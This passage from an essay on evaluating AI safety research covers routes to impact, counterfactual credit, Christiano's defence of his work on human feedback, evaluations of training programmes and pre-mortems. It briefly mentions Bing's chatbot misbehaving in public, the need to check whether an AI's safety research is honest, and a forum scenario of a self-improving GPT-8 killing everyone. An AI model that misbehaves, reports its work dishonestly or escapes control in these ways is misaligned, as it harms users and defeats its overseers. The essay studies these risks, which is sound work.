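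None of the series' reasons for pessimism or optimism directly addresses the last assumption, that people could describe the remaining problems well enough for AI to solve them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, an April 2026 experiment in having AI models do alignment research (listed in Fred Talks, 2026), provides some evidence. The task had an objective score, which most alignment problems lack, and the resulting methods did not carry over to production-scale models. The experiment therefore supports the idea that AI can work on well-specified problems, but it does not show whether people can specify the important ones.

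The community put most of the plan's money and talent into Anthropic, tests of dangerous capabilities, and safety methods for current models, all of which served to buy time or make AI labour usable. The main preparation for using that labour was early work on approaches that AI might later take much further, such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside.

If somebody had written out the route in 2024, they could have set a deadline for closing this gap. For example, they could have decided that the plan was in trouble unless, by the end of 2025, researchers had published a substantial set of alignment problems precise enough for an AI's answers to be scored. They would then have had to name the people who would write the problems. METR's October 2026 estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed suggests that the period the plan was preparing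 for is close or has already begun, although the estimate doesn't measure researchers' productivity.

The gap also gives some support to the harsher criticism in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that people who want to slow AI down cannot explain how going slower would produce more care or better decisions. The 2024 plan did explain that people would use the time to turn AI labour into solutions, but that part of the plan had received the least work.

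The series is better as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about how well the field planned. The author wrote out the plan from memory two years later, already knowing which assumptions had failed, and could easily have forgotten others that seemed important in 2024. One commenter said it was the plan of Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, and that other people had worked to keep different plans going.

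Commenters also disputed the author's claim that the AI safety community barely existed outside Anthropic. One thought the claim was false for policy and public opinion but plausible for technical research. A plan written and dated in 2024, with several groups' names on it, would have left less to dispute.

### Breakthroughs that nobody planned

Some researchers think asking for a written route does harm. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that most projects start from a theory of change or soon find a measurable task to test their ideas. AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected in a comment that nobody can identify a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs in advance. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within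 ten years. Ngo thinks curiosity often drives important science, and that constant reasoning about impact steers people away from it.

A commenter in the same discussion recalled a similar doubt from Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison, who found it hard to see how writing David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* would have scored well if someone had calculated its benefits in advance.

The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit gives Ngo's objection some support. A Google DeepMind post presents the audit as a model of well-directed research, because Anthropic's researchers got a safety test working again after it had stopped working. But the same post says the work began when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they pushed the model towards thinking it was in real use.

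In another project, Lindsey's group spent a month or two exploring what a model's "assistant" character is, with no precise goal. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that might help the model resist manipulation. The project might have failed if they had needed a measurable task from the start. Google DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team can usually find something interesting because it has excellent judgement and early access to new models, and most researchers have neither.

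The post accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but argues that too many already do because they enjoy it, and that they tend to persist too long with ideas that are not working. It recommends exploring freely for a fixed period, often two weeks, and then consciously deciding whether to continue. The recommended period is longer for work with slower feedback, such as designing new kinds of AI system.

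Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind disagreed with Ngo, arguing that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from practical, engineering-type work, so people who think such work can succeed should generally favour it. Much of their disagreement was about AI risk rather than the history of science. Ngo doubts that practical safety work reliably helps and is unsure whether most work on evaluations or governance does more good than harm. Shah accepts that any part of the field has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he expects practical work as a whole to reduce risk substantially.

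Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven most AI progress until recently, and so had helped create the danger. Ngo replied that the recent boom came after AI researchers had stopped trying to understand thinking and pursued measurable results instead. He admitted that this explanation was easy to find after the fact.

Newton and Darwin are weaker examples of curiosity as a guide than they seem, because people remember them for having succeeded. We would also need to know how many equally curious people found nothing useful, and nobody in the exchange offered a figure. Neither man had a deadline, but if dangerous AI is only a few years away, a discovery has to arrive early enough for developers to use it.

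An exploratory team can still write out the later part of its route. For example, a team studying how models represent goals can't predict what it will discover, but it can name who would use a reliable way of reading a model's goals and what they would do with it. It can leave the first step blank and set a date for deciding whether to continue. If it can't think of any discovery that would help anyone, it has no safety reason to do the work.

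Practical projects can also lack part of a route. A team may have a clear next step and a good way to measure progress, but no explanation of how these lead to the final goal. A commenter on *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* could imagine ambitious interpretability leading to a guarantee that an AI honestly reports its beliefs, but could not see an equivalent result for pragmatic interpretability.

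### How much a written route should change a belief

A convincing route is weak evidence that a project is well directed, because clever people can write one for almost anything. Suppose that 95% of sound applied projects and 85% of misdirected ones can produce a route that survives a careful reading. If 20% of projects are misdirected, producing such a route lowers the probability that a project is misdirected only to about 18%. Failing to produce one is three times as likely for a misdirected project, so it raises the probability to about 43%. That is usually enough to justify pausing to repair the route or choose a different project.

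Failure to write out a convincing route to impact is weaker evidence of misdirection in exploratory work, because many sound exploratory projects would fail too. If researchers cannot write a convincing route for 50% of misdirected exploratory projects and 40% of sound ones, a failure raises the probability of misdirection only from 20% to about 24%. A funder who applied the same standard to exploratory work as to other work would reject many good exploratory projects.

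The reason for writing out the route can also bias it. According to *Theories of Change in Reality*, a collection of essays by evaluators, people have used theories of change for more than 50 years, for purposes ranging from designing programmes to managing them. A researcher who writes one to win a grant has a reason to hide the weak steps, and one who writes it after choosing the project will tend to find a route that justifies the choice. A team can reduce both problems by having two members write the route separately before they discuss it. If they disagree about who must act or which step is weakest, the team can investigate the disagreement before starting the project.

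## Estimating what would have happened without the work

A team can have a sound route to impact and still change little if somebody else was about to produce the same result. The next check is to estimate how much later that result would have come, or how much worse it would have been, without the team. A rough estimate takes a day and a few phone calls.

### Valuing the time gained

The team begins by naming the group most likely to have done the work in its place. Groups that lose money while the problem remains unsolved are the most likely candidates. The answer should be specific, such as "the testing team at the company that released the last model"; "someone would have done it" and "nobody else cares" are too vague. Somebody should then call the named group and ask about its plans.

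Next, the team estimates how long the other group would have taken to get an equally good result, and credits the work only with the time gained. It then subtracts any harm the work does, such as helping developers release stronger models sooner. Finally, it repeats the calculation with pessimistic and optimistic inputs.

Suppose a team publishes a test for hidden abilities in January, and a company's researchers would have published an equally good one in October. Better methods will replace both after three years. Say that having the test for those three years is worth 100 units. The team's nine-month head start would be worth 25 units if the benefit were spread evenly, but the team guesses it is worth 10. Models will be more dangerous in the third year than in the first, so most of the benefit comes late, when the company's test would have been available anyway.

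The company might also have dropped its project. If there is a 15% chance that nobody else would have built the test in time, the expected gain is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 100 = 23.5 units. That 15% chance contributes 15 units, more than the 8.5 from the likely nine-month gain. The team then subtracts 2 units because the test could help the company find and sell abilities it had overlooked.

| Input | Pessimistic | Central | Optimistic |
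|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that nobody else would have built it in time | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| Benefit of the first nine months | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Harm from side effects | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Counterfactual impact | about 0 | 21.5 | 55 |

The inputs are unlikely to all be at their worst or all at their best, so the true range is probably narrower. Even the optimistic figure is little more than half of the 100 units the team would claim if it took credit for the whole result.

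Two adjustments can be large. First, if other researchers build on the test, their results may also arrive nine months early, and those months are worth more because models will be more dangerous by then. A team that claims this benefit should name the follow-up project. Second, the team could have worked on something else, and a gain of 21.5 units is a poor result if its next-best project would have gained 40.

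Finding a funded rival with the same plan is fairly strong evidence of misdirection. If 40% of misdirected projects and 10% of sound ones have such a rival, finding one raises the probability of misdirection from 20% to 50%. Not finding one lowers it only to about 14%, because companies do not publish everything they are working on.

### Average and marginal impact

A funder deciding whether to pay for one more researcher needs to know the difference that person would make, or their marginal impact, which can be far lower than the average impact per researcher. Suppose 1,000 researchers together cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, an average of 0.01 points each. If 500 researchers would have achieved 9 of those points, and each further doubling of the field adds one more, the next person adds only about 0.0014 points, a seventh of the average. Returns can also increase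 as the field grows, such as when a project needs six specialists and has five. Nobody knows which pattern AI safety follows, so a funder should at least make the estimate under both diminishing and increasing returns.

Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, estimates that each dollar of its recent grants to career programmes, in AI safety and other fields, will create about $5,500 of social benefit. It calls its numbers early and uncertain. The figure is an average, weighted by funding, over about 85% of the grants it recommended. An extra dollar would probably go to a programme that had narrowly missed selection, and would do less good than the average.

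### Why individual impacts can add up to more than the total

Sempere argues in *Shapley values* (2019) that counterfactual impact can give odd results when several people contribute to one outcome. Suppose two founders start an organisation worth 100 units, and neither could have done it alone. Each founder then has a counterfactual impact of 100 units, and adding the two gives 200, twice what the organisation is worth.

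The sum of individual impacts can also be too small. If two funders would each have paid the full cost, removing either one changes nothing, so both have a counterfactual impact of zero. The figures can't be added because each is correct only if everyone else stays.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, instead divides the total among the participants. Each participant's share is the average amount they add on arrival, taken over every order in which the participants could arrive one at a time. The first founder to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 100, so each founder gets 50.

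In another example, a project has one researcher and two funders, either of whom could pay for all of it. The three can arrive in six orders. In four of them, the researcher arrives after at least one funder and makes the project possible, so the researcher gets two-thirds of the credit. Each funder makes the project possible in only one order, by arriving immediately after the researcher, and so gets one-sixth. The shares add up to the full credit, and equal contributors get equal shares. A reference entry also titled *Shapley values* lists both properties and recommends the method to avoid counting the same impact twice.

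Two AI safety programmes can claim credit for the same success, which risks double counting. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a fundraising appeal for a scheme that lets chosen individuals give away donors' money, argues that a few successes can prove the scheme's value. One is a $143,000 grant in August 2023 that started Timaeus, a research group that later joined a larger organisation backed by a $160 million grant. The training programme MATS also cites Timaeus as a success. The appeal quotes Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, who thinks something like the group's research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

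Adding the two claims together would count much of Timaeus twice. The value of the 2023 grant also depends on what would have replaced it. According to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where*, another funder gave Timaeus $455,000 that autumn. If that money would have come regardless, the first grant gained Timaeus a few months. If the second funder gave only because Timaeus was already running, the first grant may have achieved much more.

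Shapley values work well for judging track records, but they can mislead a donor who is choosing a grant. Suppose one project is worth 3 units and another donor is 99.9% certain to fund it, while an equally expensive project is worth 1 unit and has no other backer. Funding the first project changes the expected outcome by only 0.003 units, so the donor should choose the second. Shapley values favor the first, because splitting the credit for it between the two donors still gives each of them 1.5 units, compared with 1 unit for funding the second.

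Counterfactual reasoning can leave a project unfunded. If two donors each expect the other to pay for it, neither may do so, a standoff that Manifund calls "funder chicken". The donors can address this better by talking to each other than by refining their calculations.

### Christiano's defence of his work on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards harder alignment techniques. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot it had trained with RLHF, and some people in AI safety concluded that the research had helped start a race. Christiano published a defence of his work in early 2023.

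He argued that researchers learn little about advanced alignment problems until somebody has made the basic solution work. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, share many of its parts. As for the harm, he thought RLHF mattered little to companies' income at the time, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. As the method became more valuable, somebody else became more certain to develop it. He guessed that his work at OpenAI, including early work on training language models, had made powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days sooner.

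One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that most of this effect was due to RLHF.

Christiano called this figure unreasonable until he learned that the critic was counting all spending on AI, which the critic put at $200–500 billion for 2023. Ten billion dollars is 2–5% of that, and Christiano said he could probably agree. He guessed that 2–5% more investment might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He guessed one to four weeks for the ChatGPT release as a whole. The critic's figure was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money was going more directly into building advanced AI.

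These estimates are for ChatGPT, and Christiano's research is responsible for only part of its effect. That part equals the number of weeks multiplied by the share of ChatGPT's effect that came from RLHF, and then by the share of RLHF's contribution that would have been missing without the research. The critic thought RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which gives at least four to eight weeks before allowing for other people developing the method. Using Christiano's one to four weeks and a share of a tenth gives one to three days.

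| Input | Christiano | The critic | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much RLHF improved ChatGPT | Modestly; the chat interface and easy access mattered more | Greatly, especially by stopping embarrassing answers | Train one model both ways and let hostile users attack each version |
| Whether others would have developed RLHF | Yes, by the time it mattered commercially | Doubtful, since the teams using it had ties to the same people | Teams without such ties inventing it independently |
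| How much ChatGPT raised investment | It revealed progress that GPT-4 would soon have revealed anyway | It started a race and drew in less careful companies | Company records of why budgets changed |
| How much sooner advanced AI arrives | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks | No direct test |

An experiment could largely settle how much RLHF improved the product. The evidence available in 2023 was weaker. OpenAI had one model trained on highly rated answers and another trained with RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons that showed real but modest differences. But those comparisons used ordinary tasks, so they reveal little about how a model behaves when people try to provoke it.

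Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which observers believed was trained without RLHF, then misbehaved so badly in public that the critic considered it commercially unviable. Others answered that Microsoft had trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. The episode therefore could not show whether the misbehavior came from the lack of RLHF or from poor training.

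Christiano also objected that if every influential decision in AI had as large an effect as the critic claimed, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. The example of the two founders shows that this objection is weak. Christiano later pointed out another flaw in it, which is that independent effects combine by adding their squares. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

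Another commenter noticed that replaceability reduces the benefits as well as the harm. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's team deserves little blame for the race and little credit for the progress in safety. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters. That supports his argument only if the benefits came early and the harm came late. This is plausible, because safety researchers could build on RLHF for years before it had much commercial value.

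But he conceded that most of the follow-up methods did not work well on models the size of GPT-3. He had underestimated the model size they needed by a factor of about 100. Researchers could have worked on something else in the meantime, so the head start was worth less than he had expected.

The plausible estimates of the harm range from about a day to two months of lost time. Whether the research did more good than harm depends on how much safety researchers gained from the head start and how much a lost week matters. Christiano thought a lost week mattered little, partly because so little work on reducing AI risk was being done each week in 2018. A team making the same estimate in 2026 should count a lost week as more harmful, since many more people would make use of it. The same two factors are relevant to Richard Ngo's broader claim that the whole field sped up AI.

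### Evaluations of training programmes

Training programmes have an advantage over research projects because they can compare the people they accept with those they turn away. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, audited 17 programmes and found that none had published such a comparison. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. Funders have spent at least $70 million on such programmes.

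Counterfactual estimates can change a programme's apparent cost per result several-fold. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* compares participants' careers before and after a course that cost roughly £440 per student. Of the 342 people accepted, 18 were already working on AI safety. Another 105 started afterwards, but BlueDot attributed only about 20 of those moves to the course. The course therefore cost about £1,400 for each person who started and £7,500 for each who started because of it. The figure of 20 is BlueDot's own judgement, although it could have followed the careers of the roughly 100 applicants it turned away as a comparison.

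AI Safety Camp paid for an outside assessment by Arb Research. *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* (January 2024) estimated that 5–10% of participants became researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000–30,000 each. For comparison, it estimated that funding one person to train for a year costs $53,000. This assessment too lacked a comparison group, and it warned that people who seemed to change course after the camp might not have needed the camp to do so.

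MATS relies mostly on what its alumni say. In *MATS alumni impact analysis* (2024), one respondent wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme. Ryan Kidd of MATS also cites a finding that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it, though "possibly" is weak evidence. Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated might well have entered the field anyway, in which case MATS is partly measuring how well it selects people.

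MATS (2026) treats 123 alumni's answers to a 2025 survey as an upper bound on its impact. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 cited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV and 24 professional connections. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may only help one good candidate get a job that another would have filled.

A placement adds somebody to the field only if the person would not have entered the field otherwise and the employer would not have found anyone as good. Kairos (2026) found about 80 people who had moved into full-time AI safety jobs after taking part in its training programmes. If each condition holds independently 30% of the time, Kairos added about 7 people. If each holds 70% of the time, it added about 39.

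Kairos believes it caused a large fraction of the moves, partly because many of these people had not dealt with any other AI safety organisation. But they might have met another one a year later. On the other hand, a count of added people leaves out benefits such as saving employers time on screening or bringing together the founders of a new organisation.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed, since the two groups should be almost equally able. Researchers could check from public profiles who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Kidd says MATS aims mainly to speed up careers, and researchers could measure that too by recording how long each group took to find a first job.

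The main obstacle is small samples. With 30 people on each side of the line, a programme that raised the share in safety jobs from 40% to 60% would produce a measured difference of 20 points, with a margin of error of about 25 points. With 300 on each side, the margin falls to about 8 points, but programmes would have to pool their data to reach that number.

A commenter from the training programme ML4Good objected that its courses exist mainly for the best three of about fifteen participants, and that a comparison at the borderline doesn't measure their effect on those three. When another commenter raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are reasonable, so the comparison is better for deciding whether to add places than whether to close a programme. ML4Good published its own impact assessment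 in response to the audit and aims to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

Donors can apply the same reasoning to single grants. In 2026 FutureSearch, a company that makes AI forecasting tools, forecast outcomes for 18 organisations at three funding levels each. The forecasts cost $57 in total. The difference between the forecasts with and without a grant estimates the grant's marginal effect. *AI safety grant donor forecasts* often notes in its explanations that the organisation would carry on without the donor. For example, a residency programme run by the non-profit Foresight already had a funded group who would produce work whatever the donor decided.

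Each forecast covers one narrow outcome, often a citation in official documents. FutureSearch's *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* also warns that the explanations can contain errors. Donors can adopt the practice of forecasting what would happen if no grant were made, without relying on these numbers.

### Work that AI systems will soon do themselves

The next-best group may soon consist of AI systems. Suppose a team would finish a two-year project in December 2028, and AI systems that could do the same work in a month arrive in June 2029. The team's work would then produce the result seven months earlier, even if no other people would have attempted the project for a decade. Christiano's experience with follow-up methods that needed larger models gives another reason to postpone some work, because better systems can make a problem easier and cheaper to study.

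The discount should be largest for problems with a clear score, such as the one in Anthropic's April 2026 experiment with automated researchers. It should be small for work needed before people can safely hand research over to AI, such as methods for checking whether an AI's safety research is honest. Nobody can leave those checks to the systems they test. Work that depends on other people's time, such as persuading a government to set up inspections, will also speed up less.

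Capable AI systems replace a team only if somebody pays to run them on the team's problem. Companies may prefer to use them on products, so the team should name who would pay, just as it would name a human rival. For any project longer than a year, the team should also write down when it expects AI to be able to do each part, and start with the parts people will need before AI can do them.

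## Running a pre-mortem on a safety project

In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. This makes raising doubts the task, which helps because someone who suspects that a project is pointless may keep quiet at a planning meeting, especially if the person who proposed the project is chairing the meeting. Feedback tables, written routes and counterfactual estimates contain only the doubts that team members are willing to raise. A pre-mortem takes about an hour and works best when the team has a written plan but has not yet hired anyone or promised results to a funder.

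### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the exercise and described it for managers in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). *The Pre-Mortem*, a guide by the US National Weather Service (NWS), adds timings and follow-up steps from his 2003 book. Combined, they give this procedure:

1. Everyone reads the plan or hears a briefing on it.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed completely and embarrassingly, but that nobody knows why.
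3. Each person spends about three minutes silently writing down reasons for the failure, including any that would normally be impolitic to mention.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person in turn reads out one new reason and somebody records it. They keep going round until the lists run out.
5. The team deals with the two or three most worrying reasons and arranges another meeting for the rest.
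6. The team rereads the list every three or four months.

When a leader asks what might go wrong, people tend to assume that the plan will mostly work and look for small problems. Stating as a fact that the plan has failed removes that assumption. Having people write in silence also stops the first speaker from setting the subject for everyone else.

Klein gives the example of a team building software for military planners. During the pre-mortem, a man who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. It then emerged that the developers had already built a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Klein invented the method and describes only successes, but his example shows what the exercise is meant to do, which is to bring out problems and solutions that people in the room already know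 about.

### A prompt that looks for misdirection

People told only that a project has failed tend to blame its execution. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, studied ten teams that each ran a pre-mortem early in a year-long game project. The teams mainly attributed the imagined failure to problems with executing the design, communicating with one another and making the game too complex. A safety team could avoid all of these problems and still be working on the wrong thing.

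A safety team should imagine that the project went to plan but did not reduce the risk. The leader might announce, "It is June 2028. The project met all its milestones, and the risk is unchanged." The team can't blame a late hire or a software bug, so they have to consider whether the project addressed the wrong problem, used a method that could never have worked, or produced a result that somebody else would have produced anyway. To look for harmful work, the team needs a second round in which the announcement ends "and the risk is higher than if we had never started."

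Klein asks people for every reason they can think of, but demanding a long list can make them more confident of success. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, asked students to list ways they might do badly in a real exam. Four weeks beforehand, students who listed three ways rated their likelihood of success at 6.9 on an 11-point scale, compared with 8.2 for students who listed nothing. A few minutes before the exam, students who had to list twelve ways rated their likelihood of success at 8.0, compared with 7.0 for those who listed nothing. Students found it hard to think of twelve, and seem to have concluded from this that failure was unlikely. Each group had only about 11 students, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. It still seems sensible to ask for three reasons and let people add more if they come easily.

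The leader should also ask for at least one reason that involves a choice the team is about to make. *Problems with Premortems*, a 2021 conference poster by Linnea Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Participants who imagined failure attributed the outcome to things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, more often than those who imagined success.

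In a pre-mortem, a safety team can attribute the imagined failure to causes outside its control, such as "AI progress was faster than expected" or "the companies ignored us." Both may be true, but a team that lists only such causes has no reason to change its plan.

A pre-mortem is also one-sided, since anyone can imagine a way for a good project to fail. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a pre-mortem prompt that addresses this by having AI forecasters imagine that the consensus forecast is badly wrong in each direction. A team can do the same by also imagining that it dropped the project and that everyone regretted it two years later. If the reasons for regret are specific, such as "no other group had access to the data," they belong alongside the reasons for failure in the team's decision.

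### A worked example

In an invented example, a team of five plans an 18-month project, starting in January 2027, to build 200 tasks that test whether an AI agent can attack a power company's computers without human help. AI companies would run the tasks before releasing a model and restrict any model that scored too high. The milestones are to finish the tasks by month 9, publish them by month 12 and have two AI companies using them by month 18.

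The leader asks everyone to imagine that it is June 2028 and both companies report their scores with every release, but attackers using AI are as likely to cause a blackout as they would have been without the project. Everyone then writes silently for three minutes.

An engineer writes that new models soon completed nearly every task, so the scores no longer distinguished between them. The policy officer writes that the companies published their scores but never decided what score would make them hold back a release. The security specialist writes that real attackers work alongside a model, so testing models without a human understated the danger. The most junior researcher writes that a government institute finished a similar test first. She had heard about it at a conference and assumed that the project lead knew.

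Each person then privately marks the reasons most likely to make the project worthless. The team changes its plan to address the reasons with the most marks. For each of these, it also writes down what it would expect to see, and by what date, if the problem were real.

| Reason for failure | Change to the plan | Warning sign | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government institute built the same test | Call the institute and offer to build only what it lacks | The institute already plans to cover most of the tasks | 31 January 2027 |
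| No score would have held back a release | Ask both companies to name such a score before building the tasks | Neither company has named one | 31 March 2027 |
| Attackers work alongside models | Add trials in which people with modest skills use the model | People using the model complete twice as many tasks as the model alone | 30 June 2027 |
| Models soon completed nearly every task | Build 40 hard tasks first | A new model completes more than 80% of them | 30 September 2027 |

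In the round on harm, the engineer writes that criminals used the published tasks to train their own attack tools. The team decides to publish the results but share the tasks only with testers.

The revised plan starts with phone calls instead of programming. If no score would change either company's release decision, the team can find out in three months instead of eighteen. The team also needs to agree in advance on how to respond to each warning sign.

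Writing the signs down matters because people adjust their memory of what they were trying to achieve. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked 481 American lawyers to state a minimum goal for a real case due to go to trial. After the cases ended, about 66% said they had achieved their goal, but 57% had achieved the goal they originally stated.

The team could run the whole exercise again at month 9. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, proposes a "midmortem" halfway through a project. He bases the timing on an earlier study of eight task forces, which found that teams are unusually open to changing their methods at the midpoint. His own evidence is feedback from 14 business students, so the case for the timing is mostly common sense. By month 9 the team will have results it lacked at the start and will still have half its budget.

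### What experiments on pre-mortems have found

A pre-mortem might make people less confident in a plan, help them think of more reasons why it could fail, or make the plan turn out better. The evidence is strongest for lower confidence and weakest for better results.

In 2010 Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 people at a university evaluate a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu epidemic. Some ran a pre-mortem, while others wrote a critique, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or served as a comparison group. The abstract in the conference's *Proceedings Book of Abstracts* reports that the pre-mortem reduced confidence more than any other method. *The premortem*, Collins's review of the evidence, reports that the reduction was about twice as large as the one from listing only cons.

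However, Collins adds that when participants went on to suggest solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. A safety team could likewise lose confidence and regain it in one afternoon, reassured by fixes that nobody has tried. It should record its confidence before it starts on solutions, and wait for some of the warning-sign dates to pass before it trusts any recovery in confidence.

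Later studies also found lower confidence. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem* (2020), gave 53 students a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach. Some imagined that the plan had failed, some that it had succeeded, and others did an unrelated task. Only those who imagined failure became significantly less confident than the comparison group. In a second experiment, with 43 students, working alone or in groups made no detectable difference to confidence. The studies of sports predictions and health goals also found lower confidence, especially compared with imagining success.

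Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and most of these experiments could not show whether they were. The study of lawyers could, because the researchers later learned how each case ended. Before estimating their chances, 212 of the lawyers had to give reasons why they might miss their goal, while the other 269 did not. Average confidence was 64.3% in both groups, and in both, lawyers who were more than 60% confident were overconfident.

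Nobody told the lawyers to assume that they had lost, so this was not a full pre-mortem. Eighteen of the 212 gave no reasons, and only 3.2% of the first reasons that lawyers gave concerned the skill or preparation of a lawyer on either side. The result still gives reason to doubt that a quick exercise will correct experienced people's confidence in their own work. Unlike the students, who were judging plans that meant little to them, the lawyers were judging real cases that they had taken on.

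The best-known claim about pre-mortems is Klein's 2007 statement that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%." He was citing a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. As Collins points out, that experiment found that people gave about 30% *more* reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the additional ones may have been bad.

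Better evidence on quality comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues, which Collins describes. They divided 101 experienced managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams ran a pre-mortem and the others brainstormed. Experts then scored the risks without knowing which method had produced them. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible, and more of the unexpected problems that had arisen in the real project behind the exercise. Only about ten teams used each method, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but this experiment comes closest to supporting Klein's use of the word "correctly."

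Dickinson also cites a 2009 experiment with 111 auditors in which pre-mortems beat brainstorming in both the number and quality of fraud risks identified. The advantage is less clear when the alternative is also pessimistic. In 2017, researchers at Michigan Technological University compared pre-mortems with imagining the worst case. Among 72 people evaluating their own group's plan for an engineering task, the number of reasons for failure did not differ significantly between the two methods. Among 82 people evaluating a complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons.

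The best evidence that pre-mortems improve results comes from army cadets at the same university. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 cadets worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a short pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual planning method for the other half, so differences in ability between teams can't easily explain the result. With the pre-mortem, teams made better plans and fewer errors and were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and the course took no longer overall. A 2017 account of this research also reports fewer fouls and no extra time, though it counts 52 cadets. But teams see immediately and clearly how they did on a field challenge, which is seldom true in AI safety research.

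In other studies, people identified problems but did little to fix them. Gandhi and colleagues found no difference in the action people took to improve their results. The ten game teams produced an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies, yet few simplified games they had described as too complex. The study of game teams had no comparison group, so those teams might have done even less without the exercise. A safety team should therefore judge its pre-mortem by what the team removed from the plan or did differently the next week.

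Users of the method often praise it. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 pre-mortems over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and strongly favoured the method. The review is useful evidence that busy organisations find the exercise worth an hour, but it can't show how the same projects would have gone without it. Veinott also worked on the 2010, 2020 and 2023 studies, so the research is less independent than a reader might assume from the number of papers. None of these experiments tested whether a pre-mortem helps researchers choose a better project.

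### How much a pre-mortem should change a belief

A drop in confidence after a pre-mortem is almost no evidence that a project is misdirected. In the flu experiment, everyone judged the same plan, and their confidence fell by different amounts because they used different methods. Even a team with an excellent project should expect to feel less confident after spending an hour imagining its failure.

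A long list of reasons for failure isn't much evidence either, because nearly every team can produce one. Miller, who led a team that reviewed military concepts and strategies for the Pentagon, recalls that in a couple of dozen reviews, the reviewers always learned something new from the pre-mortem. That is a good reason to run one, but if reviewers learn something new about every plan, the fact that they did so doesn't help distinguish good plans from bad ones.

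The team learns more by investigating the most serious reason. In the worked example, it might call both companies and find that neither would delay a release, whatever the score. Suppose, as a guess, that teams find a serious objection they still cannot answer after a month in 50% of misdirected projects and 20% of sound ones. Finding such an objection would raise the probability of misdirection from 20% to about 38%, while finding none would lower it to about 14%. The team should set the one-month deadline before it starts looking for an answer.

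### Failures that nobody on the team can imagine

A pre-mortem can bring out what someone in the room already knows or suspects, but not a failure that everyone's beliefs rule out. All five people in the worked example assume that the danger begins when a company releases a model. However honest they were, none of them would write that the damage came from a model a company was using internally, and that a test before release was therefore too late.

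Adding more people who think alike does not solve the problem. If each person independently has a 30% chance of listing the reason the project will fail, five people have an 83% chance of finding it between them, and ten have a 97% chance. Now suppose that nobody who shares the team's worldview can see half of all fatal reasons, and that each person has a 60% chance of listing any of the others. The average is still 30% per person, but five people now find the fatal reason only 49% of the time. Ten people reach about 50%, and adding more similar colleagues cannot raise the chance above that.

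A thread on a forum for effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, is an example of this. A user asked people to imagine that GPT-8 arrived in 2026, then about three years away, improved itself rapidly and killed everyone. In the scenario, AI safety work had grown steadily but had not been enough. The user then asked what the biggest and most obvious mistakes had been.

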